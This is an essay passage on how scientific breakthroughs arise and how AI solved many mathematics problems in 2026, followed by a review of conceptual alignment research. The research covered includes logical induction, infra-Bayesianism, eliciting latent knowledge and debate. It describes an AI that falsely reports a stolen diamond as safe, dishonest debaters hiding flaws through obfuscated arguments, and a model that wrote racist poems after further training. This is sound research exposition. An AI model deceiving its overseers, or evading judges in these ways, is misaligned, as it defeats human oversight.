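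Krauss's statistics suggest a larger role for data. In *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024), he found that 94% of major discoveries across the sciences involved observation and 75% involved experiments. *Discovery tools* classifies 149 of 533 Nobel-winning discoveries as new methods or instruments, and ten of these each led to at least four later prizes. Both counts are biased towards work that could be tested, because Nobel committees usually wait for confirmation. Higgs and Englert received their prize 49 years after their papers, and only because experimenters at CERN had found the predicted particle the year before.

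A physicist quoted in Mind Matters (2025) argues that new knowledge comes either from data that truly don't fit established theories or from careful thought about what those theories imply together. General relativity came mostly from the second route, which is also open to people without experiments. The 1971 proof that Weinberg's model was renormalizable is further evidence that data are not the only trigger. It drew theorists to the model two years before the discovery of neutral currents, so for a time a mathematical result, rather than the usual experiment, persuaded people which of many possible theories deserved their attention. Pure theory can therefore advance suddenly in this way, but only if researchers agree on a property that a good theory should have, as physicists did about renormalizability. Looking back in 2003, Weinberg thought they had been right to look for renormalizability,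 though not for the reasons they had at the time.

### Normal science, crisis and revolution

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) described science as a cycle. A paradigm, in his main sense of the word, is a widely accepted achievement that gives researchers model problems and solutions. During normal science, they use it to solve further puzzles, and their results accumulate. Some puzzles resist every attempt to solve them. If these anomalies become serious enough, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, and the field enters a crisis in which unusual ideas multiply. The crisis ends in a revolution if a rival paradigm replaces the old one. Kuhn also called successive paradigms incommensurable, meaning that scientists have no common standard for comparing them.

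Quantum theory fits this account well, at least up to the revolution. General relativity fits less well, because few physicists thought gravity was in crisis in 1907, though Kuhn placed the crisis earlier, in the failure to understand the motion of light. The Standard Model fits worst. Many theorists had become disillusioned with quantum field theory by the late 1950s, and their confusion ended when others showed that a quantum field theory worked after all.

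Weinberg admired Kuhn's description of normal science, because agreement on a common framework lets researchers concentrate on the calculations and experiments that can prove the framework wrong, but he rejected incommensurability. In The New York Review of Books he distinguished the "hard" part of a theory, mainly its equations and the phenomena they apply to, from the "soft" part, the picture of reality that people use to explain why the equations work. Revolutions change the soft part, while the hard part survives as an approximation. For example, Newton's formula for the energy of motion, ½mv², differs from Einstein's by less than one part in 100 million at the Earth's orbital speed.

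Krauss's finding that scientists have abandoned only 1% of more than 750 major discoveries is weak evidence for accumulation, because the way he chose the discoveries makes a low figure almost inevitable. Of the 761 discoveries, 533 won Nobel prizes, and the other 228 came from seven books that list the greatest scientists and their discoveries. Writers of such books naturally leave out most ideas that scientists have since dropped, such as caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be. Kuhn had warned about this in 1962, when he compared learning about science from textbooks to learning about a country from a tourist brochure. He argued that textbooks present only the facts and theories still in use, which makes the history of science look like steady accumulation.

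The measure also misses changes in the theory behind a discovery. Bohr's energy levels for hydrogen are still correct to a good approximation, so his discovery has survived, but physicists no longer believe in the orbits he derived them from. Newton's laws have also survived, but Kindi (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model*, explains that for Kuhn they count as a special case of Einstein's theory only after physicists have reinterpreted their terms. Krauss and Kuhn can therefore both be right, because Krauss is asking whether results last and Kuhn is asking whether the concepts behind them do.

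Counting revolutions directly is also difficult. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) treats paradigm-shifting discoveries as the extreme tail of a distribution and considers only shifts that a single discovery caused. This approach fits general relativity reasonably well. The Standard Model would be hard to include, because it needed all of the papers of 1954, 1964, 1967, 1971 and 1973, and none of them changed physics alone.

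Changes of concept also matter to people who fund research because they can make work in progress useless, even though finished discoveries usually survive. By 1926 physicists had spent more than a decade refining models of helium's electron orbits, and soon almost nobody had any use for better ones. Most of those models never became major discoveries, so Krauss's count doesn't measure the effort that went into them.

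## Whether more research effort brings breakthroughs sooner

The number of physicists grew about a hundredfold during the twentieth century, but new fundamental theories did not arrive any faster. Economists have found a similar pattern in industry. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2010s, while research effort rose by a factor of 23.

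Still, chips would have improved much more slowly without the extra researchers. The size of the fall also depends on what counts as equal progress. Bloom and his co-authors gave every doubling the same weight, although each one adds as many transistors to a chip as all the earlier doublings combined.

### Duplicated work

Research productivity can fall because ideas get harder to find as a field advances, or because a larger number of researchers repeat more of one another's work. Economists' growth models separate the two:

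growth rate of technology = constant × S^σ / A^β

Here *S* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology they have already reached. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent σ is below 1 if researchers duplicate work.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and ten researchers would take an average of 20 years to solve a problem. Doubling their number makes them only √2 times as fast, so the average wait falls to about 14 years. Forty researchers would take ten years, and 160 would take five. If no work were duplicated, 40 researchers would take five years.

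In this model, a large enough team can solve any problem arbitrarily quickly, even with duplication. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell's (2026) analysis for the research group Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If the limit in the example above were 50, 160 researchers would still need about nine years.

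Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than this limit has. The limit will matter more if AI makes researchers plentiful, and what happens then depends on how fast people and AI systems get better at dividing and combining work:

- If this ability grows at least as fast as research effort, progress accelerates as the standard models predict.
- If it grows more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but later.
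- If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents and comparing their progress over a fixed period. He expects copies of one model to share its biases, and says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr".

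Some of the limits he describes come from experiments, which theorists mostly don't need. But proofs also have to come in a certain order. Wiles started work on the modularity conjecture only after Ribet had shown that proving it would settle Fermat's Last Theorem. If more people had worked on the conjecture in 1980, they would not have known this.

### Multiple discovery

If a discovery is within reach of several people at once, one more researcher will change its date very little. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 34 had four to nine. Merton thought that many apparently single discoveries were also multiple, because scientists who hear that a rival has finished often abandon their own work and leave no record of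 it.

Critics object that many of these "multiples" were different results that later scientists put under one name. Historians credit about a dozen people with discovering the conservation of energy in the first half of the nineteenth century. Kuhn pointed out in 1959 that hardly any two of them had said the same thing.

Merton's counts also allow a rough estimate of how much work researchers duplicate. The psychologist Dean Simonton showed in 1979 that a simple chance model fits lists of multiple discoveries fairly well. The model assumes that independent discoverers are scattered at random across possible discoveries, with an average of *m* for each. There should then be *m*/3 times as many triple discoveries as double ones. Merton counted 51 triples and 179 doubles, which gives an *m* of about 0.85. At that value, scientists make 57% of the possible discoveries, and a third of their successes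 repeat someone else's. Doubling the effort would double *m* and raise the 57% to 82%. That is only 43% more discoveries, which corresponds to an exponent σ of about 0.5.

The estimate assumes that all discoveries are equally hard and that each multiple on the list is a single result found more than once. If many of the multiples were really different results, scientists duplicated less work than the estimate implies, and the exponent is closer to 1. That would strengthen the case for hiring more researchers, though it would also weaken Merton's evidence that discoveries are inevitable.

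### The surge of 2026

In 2026 AI companies and hobbyists suddenly put far more effort into open problems than mathematicians could. They began with those of Paul Erdős, who posed thousands, mostly in number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). The mathematician Thomas Bloom had collected many of them on a website. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, he and the site's users reclassified 111 problems from open to solved, some because somebody had found an old proof. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

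The early success rates were low. In January a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 of the open problems with the company's Gemini model, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 out of 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. In October OpenAI reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a higher rate of roughly one in eleven.

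Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the change on a fixed scale. He ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers, then compared the last six months with the previous half-century:

| Rank | Solved 1975–2025 | Old rate per problem | Solved since May 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% a year | 5 | 96 times |
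| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% a year | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% a year | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% a year | 63 | 47 times |

The 32 solutions in the top 100 exceed the total for 1992 to 2025. Across the top 300, the 95 solutions equal about 27 years of progress at the old pace. Under the model of unknown difficulty, if total effort on these problems had been growing by 3% a year, those six months would be equivalent to slightly more than doubling all the work mathematicians had ever done on them.

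The computing cost little by comparison. Binder estimates that finding a solution cost an average of $110 in computing for the nine problems with usable data, though the figure is very uncertain because AI companies publish so little. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from August, gives a total of roughly $2,000 for all ten. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations was the exception. Binder estimates that it took $2.7 million of computing, and it used about 400,000 times as much computation as the cheapest of the nine. Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform prior would predict a spread that wide.

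Nobody could have hired mathematicians to produce these solutions for $110 each, so the surge is a poor test of what happens when a field hires more of the same people. In *Mathematics and AI*, the computer scientist Goldberg (2026) argues that a key ingredient is the models' absorption of all past work in mathematics, which no person can match. The surge also provides little evidence about the exponent for duplicated work, because most of the October results each came from one prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Four thousand agents can work on 4,000 separate problems without duplicating effort, but a funder interested in one problem needs to know what a second agent would add.

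### The failures nobody reports

Early in 2026, Tao described AI's achievements in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He and three colleagues did report the failures when they tried AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer programs by trial and selection, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight.

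AI companies have usually been less open. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. In September Tao (2026) complained that companies' refusal to publish negative results was one reason nobody could tell which problems were still hard for AI. In October OpenAI disclosed the number of problems attempted, but Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

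This objection doesn't undermine Binder's speed-up, because his list includes every highly ranked problem, whether or not anyone tried to solve it with AI. Unreported failures matter more to someone choosing a problem. A funder can see that a third of the top 300 problems were solved, but can't see which of the others remained unsolved after months of serious effort and which nobody attempted.

More AI effort may also discourage human effort. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because there was no longer any point. Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a rush to solve it with AI, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising directions secret. Yin and Wang's programming contests produced fewer than half as many records when entrants couldn't see one another's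 work, so secrecy could slow progress considerably.

### Three counterexamples

Three of the best-known AI results of 2026 disproved or answered "no" to a general statement by constructing an object that breaks it.

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly the same distance apart. A square grid does well. With unit spacing, each point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 equals both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, and this makes about 8*n* pairs. Other distances do better on larger grids, but the total grows only slightly faster than *n*, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May a model from OpenAI found a family of arrangements that beats the grid by a fixed power of *n*. The model used algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that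 extend the whole numbers. OpenAI had not built the model for mathematics and was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems.

People improved the construction within weeks. Thomas Bloom and three other mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on how slowly the sums and products of a set of numbers can both grow.

The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 concerns maps that calculate new coordinates from old ones using polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. The conjecture was that if this determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse the first. In July Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a map in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place, so no map can reverse it. Checking the example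 takes only routine algebra, but *Brute intelligence*, by benn, reports that Tao said it "appears like a massive miracle". In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, says he would still like to be able to "tell a story" about why it works.

Every square matrix of complex numbers maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Operators are the counterpart of matrices in infinitely many dimensions, and the invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the setting closest to ordinary geometry, likewise maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the origin alone. By the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators on other kinds of space that map no such subspace into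 itself. In December 2026 Claude constructed one on Hilbert space in a five-page paper, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

### Search through known ideas, or new concepts

The surge may have occurred because the problems could be solved by searching through existing ideas and nobody had done so, or because they needed new concepts, which AI models supplied. If the first explanation is right, the surge supports the model of separate prerequisites and provides little evidence about problems for which an idea is still missing.

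In August, the mathematician Gowers (2026), writing in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, leaned towards the first explanation. He observed that AI had solved nearly all of its most famous problems by finding counterexamples, though he doubted that this in itself explained its success. AI models know a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they can try many unpromising ideas until one succeeds. Experts were often amazed by a result at first, then decided that a specialist given the right small hint could have found it fairly easily.

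The models seemed to lack a "nose", a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often failed to solve a problem but reduced it to a narrower question. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress. He suspected that published proofs are poor training for this sense because they leave out the dead ends.

Kasra Rafi and Bruce Schneier made a stronger claim the same month in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They divided AI's results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques, and argued that no AI had yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem. Their main example of a new use of known techniques was the unit distance result. They thought that an expert in algebraic number theory who set out to disprove the conjecture would probably have succeeded,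 but that such experts had no reason to look at it, and most people who did look were trying to prove it.

Later results have largely refuted the idea that AI is especially good at counterexamples. Counterexamples make up only 21% of OpenAI's October results, according to Leech and colleagues. Binder found that, among the top 300 problems, explicit counterexamples account for a fifth of AI's solutions and a quarter of the solutions people found over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds make up a third of each group.

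The claim about recombination has held up much better. It fits the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the fast algorithm for 3SUM, which both relied mainly on older ideas. Some Erdős problems did not require recombination. Nine of the 13 that DeepMind's team settled in January already had solutions in the literature, and in December 2025 two amateurs announced an AI solution to a problem that Erdős had resolved in a 1977 paper.

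A few results are harder to classify. OpenAI's October release included an answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had shown in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The obvious way to extend their proof required a suitable kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model proved without such a formula that no algorithm exists for fractions either, in a 62-page argument that depends on two other new theorems from the same release. The proof looks more like sustained construction than a lucky find. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may also belong here.

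AI can also produce the material for a concept without recognising the concept. In October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for especially complicated patterns in the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. It produced a program of about 50 lines. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of 2. By analysing the short version, the group discovered very large higher-dimensional cubes in a structure that mathematicians had studied for 50 years.

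Gowers said he would be convinced that AI had gone beyond search if it produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is to find the size of the largest set of points with no three in a line, in an *n*-dimensional grid with three points along each side. The best upper limit had been only a little below 3ⁿ, and a completely unexpected method reduced it to about 2.756ⁿ. Other mathematicians then rushed to apply the method elsewhere.

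OpenAI's October 2026 bound on matrix multiplication comes close to qualifying as a new concept, since it far surpassed the old record with a different method and others extended it within weeks. Its ingredients were mostly decades old, but so were those of the 2016 cap-set proof, which took only a few pages of polynomials and elementary linear algebra. If that proof counts as a new concept because it used known ingredients in a way nobody had thought of, the same standard should apply to OpenAI's bound. The evidence that AI doesn't produce new ideas is therefore weaker than the expert reactions suggest, though there is still good evidence that AI has not built a theory on the scale of Grothendieck's.

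No one knows how many problems need such a theory. The solved ones can't be used to estimate the number, because problems within reach of existing ideas are solved first. About 205 of Binder's top 300 problems are still open. Some may need only more searching, and others may need a concept that no amount of searching will produce.

Every problem in these counts also had a precise statement before AI was used on it, so OpenAI's 4,000 could not have included a foundational problem that nobody has managed to state properly. In July Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that AI models were "abysmal" at asking questions of their own, and that nearly everything they came up with was boring, obviously true or obviously false.

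## The record of conceptual alignment research so far

Conceptual alignment researchers often have to work out how to state their problem precisely before anyone, human or AI, can try to solve it. Over the past decade, at least five lines of research have produced theorems, but none has yet given AI developers a reliable method for making advanced AI do what people intend.

### Logical induction and MIRI

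The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. Researchers in this area ask how an ideal agent would reason and choose if it were part of the world it was reasoning about. One question was how such an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Standard probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1, however long its proof, so it can't represent this uncertainty. An AI would face this uncertainty when predicting its successor's behaviour, because what a program will do is a mathematical fact about its code, and the AI can't work out all such facts in advance.

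*Logical Induction* (2016) treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose an agent considers the digits of π at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For each position, it sets a price of 30 cents on a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A trader could sell one share for every position and wait for somebody to calculate the digits. If about one in ten is a 7, the trader gains an average of 20 cents a share forever. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, long before it can calculate the digits.

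Many other good properties follow from the same criterion. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) mentions that logical inductors often recognise patterns before they can prove them, and that they trust their own later reasoning. The 2016 paper also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to use, and its guarantees set no limit on how long an agent will take to reach good beliefs. Logical induction was a large advance on one well-chosen question, but it doesn't address what an agent should want.

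In 2017 MIRI moved much of its effort to new, more engineering-heavy research, most of which it kept private. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on this research. A shorter notice, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, quotes executive director Nate Soares as saying that these directions had "largely failed", since neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. His comment did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to work on.

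MIRI's later statements were about the whole field. In January 2024 its new chief executive wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That December, MIRI (2024) said it now focused on informing policymakers and the public. MIRI's complaint was that alignment research was too slow compared with AI development, and neither statement rests on a failed theorem.

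### Infra-Bayesianism and natural abstractions

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, was among the work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020. Kosoy and Appel wanted to know how an agent can learn about a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe. Most guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one hypothesis is exactly right, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than the world around it.

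Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose every odd-numbered flip of a coin comes up heads, while the even-numbered flips follow a rule the agent can't represent. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis "odd flips are heads, and even flips could be anything". Mathematically, this hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the action with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set. By 2025 they had proved limits on how much such agents lose while learning, for several kinds of decision problem. These theorems concern idealised learners, and nobody has shown that they apply to the neural networks that companies train.

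John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions is about whether different minds tend to form the same concepts. If they do, an AI's internal model should contain something that matches a human concept, and people could refer to it when telling the AI what they want.

Wentworth and David Lorell proved that this must happen under certain conditions. For example, suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two halves of a container of gas. Alice has a concept, such as temperature, that she can work out from either half alone. Bob has a concept that accounts for everything the halves have in common, so once he knows its value, he can learn nothing more about one half from the other. The halves are then independent, but each still determines the value of Alice's concept. This is possible only if that value can't vary once the value of Bob's concept is fixed, so Bob's concept determines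 Alice's.

The theorem still holds approximately if its conditions hold approximately. But researchers would need experiments to find out whether the conditions hold for concepts such as "harm" or "consent" in a real AI model, and that is probably the harder part of the problem.

### From latent knowledge to estimates without sampling

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its first large research problem was eliciting latent knowledge, which means training an AI to report what it believes instead of what a human would believe. In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond and a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. An honest AI would report the theft, but one that had learned to imitate human judgement would say the diamond was safe. Both would give the same answers in every training case that humans could judge correctly, so training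 on those answers can't reliably favour the honest one.

ARC found no method that worked in the worst case. In 2022 it began developing heuristic arguments, a way of estimating what a computation will do without proving the result or running the computation many times. ARC's *Competing with sampling* reports that progress sped up in 2025 after ARC chose a more specific goal. The goal was to estimate a neural network's average output from its structure, at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time.

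Knowing a network's structure can make the probability of rare events much easier to estimate. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so detecting it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the chance of each separately, with about three million trials in total.

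ARC reached its goal for one class of networks in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers simple networks with random weights. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates how its average, spread and finer features change from layer to layer. For a network with *n* units per layer and a target error of ε, the two methods take about

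sampling: n² / ε² steps        ARC's algorithm: n / ε² steps

In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units each, ARC's best algorithms sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation, but they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised them for the hardware. ARC's later paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for other problems, including random 3-SAT formulas.

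The networks in these tests were untrained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and says the next step, keeping the estimate accurate as training changes the network, will be much harder. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

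Cryptography suggests one reason for the difficulty. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates it. An optimistic comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that networks somehow learn during training when to combine facts such as "apples fall" and "pears fall" into one theory, and that a search for explanations might make similar choices. The analogy is reasonable but weak evidence, because training has an error to reduce and nobody has yet defined the equivalent for explanations.

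### AI safety via debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. A debater who makes a false claim has to defend it by breaking it into smaller claims, and the opponent chooses one to attack, until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. Irving and his coauthors proved that debate could let a judge limited to fast computation decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

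The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when that power is limited. A dishonest debater can break a claim into many parts so that everyone knows one must be false but nobody can find it. A 2024 protocol avoided this by requiring debaters to write out their whole argument, but this gave up much of the efficiency that had made debate attractive.

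*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to keep the short debates. One debater, the prover, divides the claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover must then identify a wrong probability, so it loses if neither debater can find the flaw in its argument. Some correct arguments also lose, because the method accepts only stable ones, whose conclusions hold under small changes in those probabilities.

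*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of catching an error. If Alice had said 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would change the answer. Bob could then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she would lose.

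If the debate continues this way for five levels, Bob has at least a (1/4)⁵, or one in 1,024, chance of finding a false claim at the bottom. About 3,000 repetitions would catch a lie with 95% probability, whereas checking every branch would mean examining 99⁵ claims, about 9.5 billion. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which the 2025 protocol could not guarantee.

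Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Like the relativization barrier for P versus NP, this result shows researchers which assumption to drop. To do better, a protocol has to use some known structure in how people judge.

Other recent work examines what the theory had left out. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) introduced a measure of how much of a debate the judge has to read. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues pointed out that debate is meant to be a training method, yet most theorists had studied debaters who already knew how the judge would decide. The paper identifies cases where opposing debaters can never learn the right answers but cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

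They also found that wrong verdicts can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. In some cases, a learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of *d* × *k* when the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. Ignoring constant factors, if *d* is 10, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to about 1,000 mistakes, compared with about 140 in ordinary online learning. Human judges make mistakes, so this may be a more serious problem for debate than the limits on which questions it can handle.

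### Which pattern the record fits

Progress in debate theory looks incremental. Researchers found a defect in each protocol, and the next protocol removed it with some trade-off. Nobody knows how many steps are left. Logical induction was a single large advance, and MIRI has announced nothing comparable in the ten years since. ARC's history falls in between, with several years of reformulation followed by a burst of results. Its 2026 algorithm was a refined version of one it published in 2022.

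The lack of a full solution is weak evidence about either pattern. The five lines of research have run for a combined total of about 37 years, counting agent foundations from 2013, debate from 2018, infra-Bayesianism from 2020 and the other two from 2021. If each line had a 1% chance per year of a full solution, the chance of none by now would be 69%. At 5% per year it would still be 15%. The published record also leaves out most of the work that MIRI said had failed, so it probably makes the typical project look better than it was.

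No good count of conceptual alignment researchers seems to exist. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* covers AI safety as a whole, and its author had to guess what share of some organisations' staff work on safety. But the groups are clearly small. Five people wrote the 2017 paper on logical induction and six wrote the one on prover-estimator debate. In June 2026 the founders of a new nonprofit wrote in *Sequent* that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory. They hoped to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

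### How far the comparison with mathematics holds

The waiting times for famous conjectures are a poor guide to progress in alignment, because alignment researchers don't agree on what the problem is. Mathematicians agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before anyone proved it. The five lines of alignment research address different questions, and complete success in one would leave large gaps. A perfect debate protocol would still need a judge who is usually right, and ARC's estimates would need a definition of the outcomes to avoid. One ARC researcher says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is choosing what to align a model to.

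Nobody can check a definition the way they check a proof, but mathematics sometimes shows that a definition is wrong. ARC's goal at first was that every network should have a short explanation from which an algorithm could estimate the network's average output. An explanation could meet this requirement by stating the average, so ARC now requires the explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network. Similarly, the main theorem in the first preprint on prover-estimator debate was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

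A definition can also support correct theorems about the wrong thing, which is harder to detect. Lean could confirm every step in Li and colleagues' paper without showing that people's judgements behave as the paper assumes. ARC wants "mechanistic" estimates but still has no clear definition of the word. It also hopes to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated that goal as a precise conjecture.

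Experiments on AI models avoid part of this difficulty. In a 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic notes that many alignment failures, such as deception, have public benchmarks, whereas progress on problems such as eliciting latent knowledge is hard to judge.

Mathematicians were once in a similar position with the cohomology theory that Weil suggested, but they knew what it had to do, so they could recognise it when Grothendieck built it. Logical induction is the closest parallel in alignment, because a single criterion implies many properties that researchers already wanted. When a definition does this, researchers have some reason to trust it, even though nobody can prove it is the right one.

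Mathematicians also had no deadline. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that a catastrophic loss of control over AI was a meaningful risk in the very near term. In November he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. Irving told Reed (2026) that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but that it could take 10 to 20. At the rate famous conjectures have been solved, about 1% a year, the chance of a solution within three years is about 3%.

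AI could raise that rate, as it did in mathematics in 2026. Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. But Sequent's founders, who include Irving, concede that models still lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part. A short deadline therefore favours questions that researchers have already made precise, such as ARC's estimation problems, even if other questions matter more.

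### Whether alignment needs a breakthrough

Yudkowsky and Soares think that theoretical progress comes in rare breakthroughs and that nobody is close to one. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the field to alchemy. Developers grow AI systems by training them and don't understand the result, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of what a much more capable system would do. Engineers usually learn from failures, but people might not survive the first failure of a superintelligence. Soares also argues that much of the missing research has to happen in sequence, so a late start is hard to make up for. He and Yudkowsky want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and they don't conclude that a funder should simply wait for the breakthrough.

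Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly expect to make progress by testing and improving methods on successive models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, assumes that AI abilities won't jump far ahead without a comparable increase in computing or research effort. If that is right, developers can find problems in one generation of models and fix them before the next. Incremental progress in alignment would then depend on AI itself advancing without large, sudden jumps.

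Not everyone at these companies is optimistic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. He thinks the problem could be as hard as the Apollo programme, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. The Apollo programme took enormous effort but did not require new physics.

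Irving disagrees with the companies about how far good behaviour will generalise. He told Reed that he and Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019. One of his examples is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022 that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After the team trained it on poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The team could see and correct this failure, which supports the companies' approach for models that people can still supervise. Irving expects a major change when models surpass their supervisors, and there is no direct evidence yet of what happens then.

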